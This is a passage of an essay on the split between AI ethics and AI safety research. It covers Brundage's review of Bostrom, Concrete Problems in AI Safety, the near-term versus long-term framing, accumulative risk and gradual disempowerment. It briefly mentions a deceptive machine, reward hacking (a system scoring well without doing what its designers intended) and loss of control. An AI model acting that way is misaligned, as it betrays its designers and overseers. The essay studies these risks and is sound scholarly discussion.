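- Bostrom wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but Bostrom said little about which technologies to choose or how to change their pace. Scholars of responsible innovation already knew how complicated it is to intervene in research while it is going on.
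- Bostrom wanted AI projects to collaborate. He did not explain how to persuade competing companies to do so, for example by investing in one another.
- Bostrom hoped for a stronger safety culture among scientists and engineers, without saying how anyone could create one.
- Bostrom proposed that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage replied that calls to build shared values into technology were not new, so it was unclear how much progress this represented.

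Brundage added that AI already affected billions of people every day, so it might be important to govern it more democratically whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

These criticisms still apply. Casar's proposed ban on self-improvement would put the first half of Bostrom's pacing principle into law, and legislators still have to say which research it covers. Brundage also treated the intelligence explosion as an open question, while many of his colleagues seem to have felt they had to either endorse it or leave it alone. He applied his own field's knowledge to the part Bostrom understood least. But this was a four-page book review by one doctoral student, and few people seem to have followed his example, given how few papers on institutions Bareis and colleagues found nine years later.

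### Attempts at joint work

In 2016 a group of AI researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recast some of the philosophers' worries as engineering problems. In Roytburg and Miller's account, Bostrom's paperclip story is related to the problem of harmful side effects, and the fear of a deceptive machine is related to "reward hacking", where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Engineers could now study such problems in existing systems without taking a position on superintelligence. AI ethicists gained much less, because the paper did not settle who should choose the systems' goals.

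Others tried to end the quarrel between people concerned with near-term AI and people concerned with long-term AI. In 2018 Baum argued that both sides had more in common with each other than with researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and don't ask whether it benefits society. This is probably true, but it doesn't help a funder choose between the two sides when there is only enough money for one.

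Two years later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone proposed dropping the simple division into near and long term because it mixes up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Automated AI research is a good example of why it helps to separate these questions. By late 2026 it had become a present-day subject, but its worst possible effects were just as extreme as before and still very uncertain. Someone who had classified it as "long-term" in 2018 would have had to reclassify it, although only some of the reasons for that label had changed.

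The most ambitious proposal is Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, in which the risk builds up from smaller harms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a severe shock such as a war or a financial crash has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. If each shock has a 1 in 100 chance of making a healthy society collapse, the risk of collapse over 50 years is about 1 percent. If disinformation, surveillance and job losses raise that chance to 1 in 5, the 50-year risk rises to about 18 percent, without more frequent shocks or a superintelligence.

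Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest treating today's biased algorithms and a future loss of control as points on one scale, along which people gradually lose power over their lives. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment would also fit on this scale.

AI ethicists gain from this approach because it makes their usual subjects relevant to human survival. Ethicists who reject it can say that exploiting a gig worker is wrong even if civilisation is in no danger, and that nobody should have to mention extinction to be heard. Existential-risk researchers gain an argument that includes institutions and doesn't depend on step 4 of Good's argument. Many would still object that a collapse is not an existential catastrophe if society can recover from it. STS scholars get the attention to institutions they asked for, but may well doubt that one number can express a society's resilience.

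The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists to bring the fields of AI safety and AI ethics together, yet Roytburg and Miller note that even its calls for papers tend to put them in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this sort of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which one group handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody examines how the two interact. They prefer "critical bridging", in which people work together on shared problems and state openly where they still disagree. They also acknowledge that compromise is risky, because a company could use a show of cooperation to make weak safeguards look respectable.

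Roytburg and Miller propose a shared test that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups of people fairly. This test would be useful but would not help determine whether AI research will speed itself up.

The sentence about 2030 would be a better subject for joint work on that question. If an AI company agreed, STS scholars could spend a year inside it recording which jobs people hand over to machines, which they take back, and who checks the results. Forecasters could publish probabilities for what they would find before the year began. The forecasters would have to define their terms clearly enough for the observers to apply them, and the observers would have to say in advance what would count as automation.
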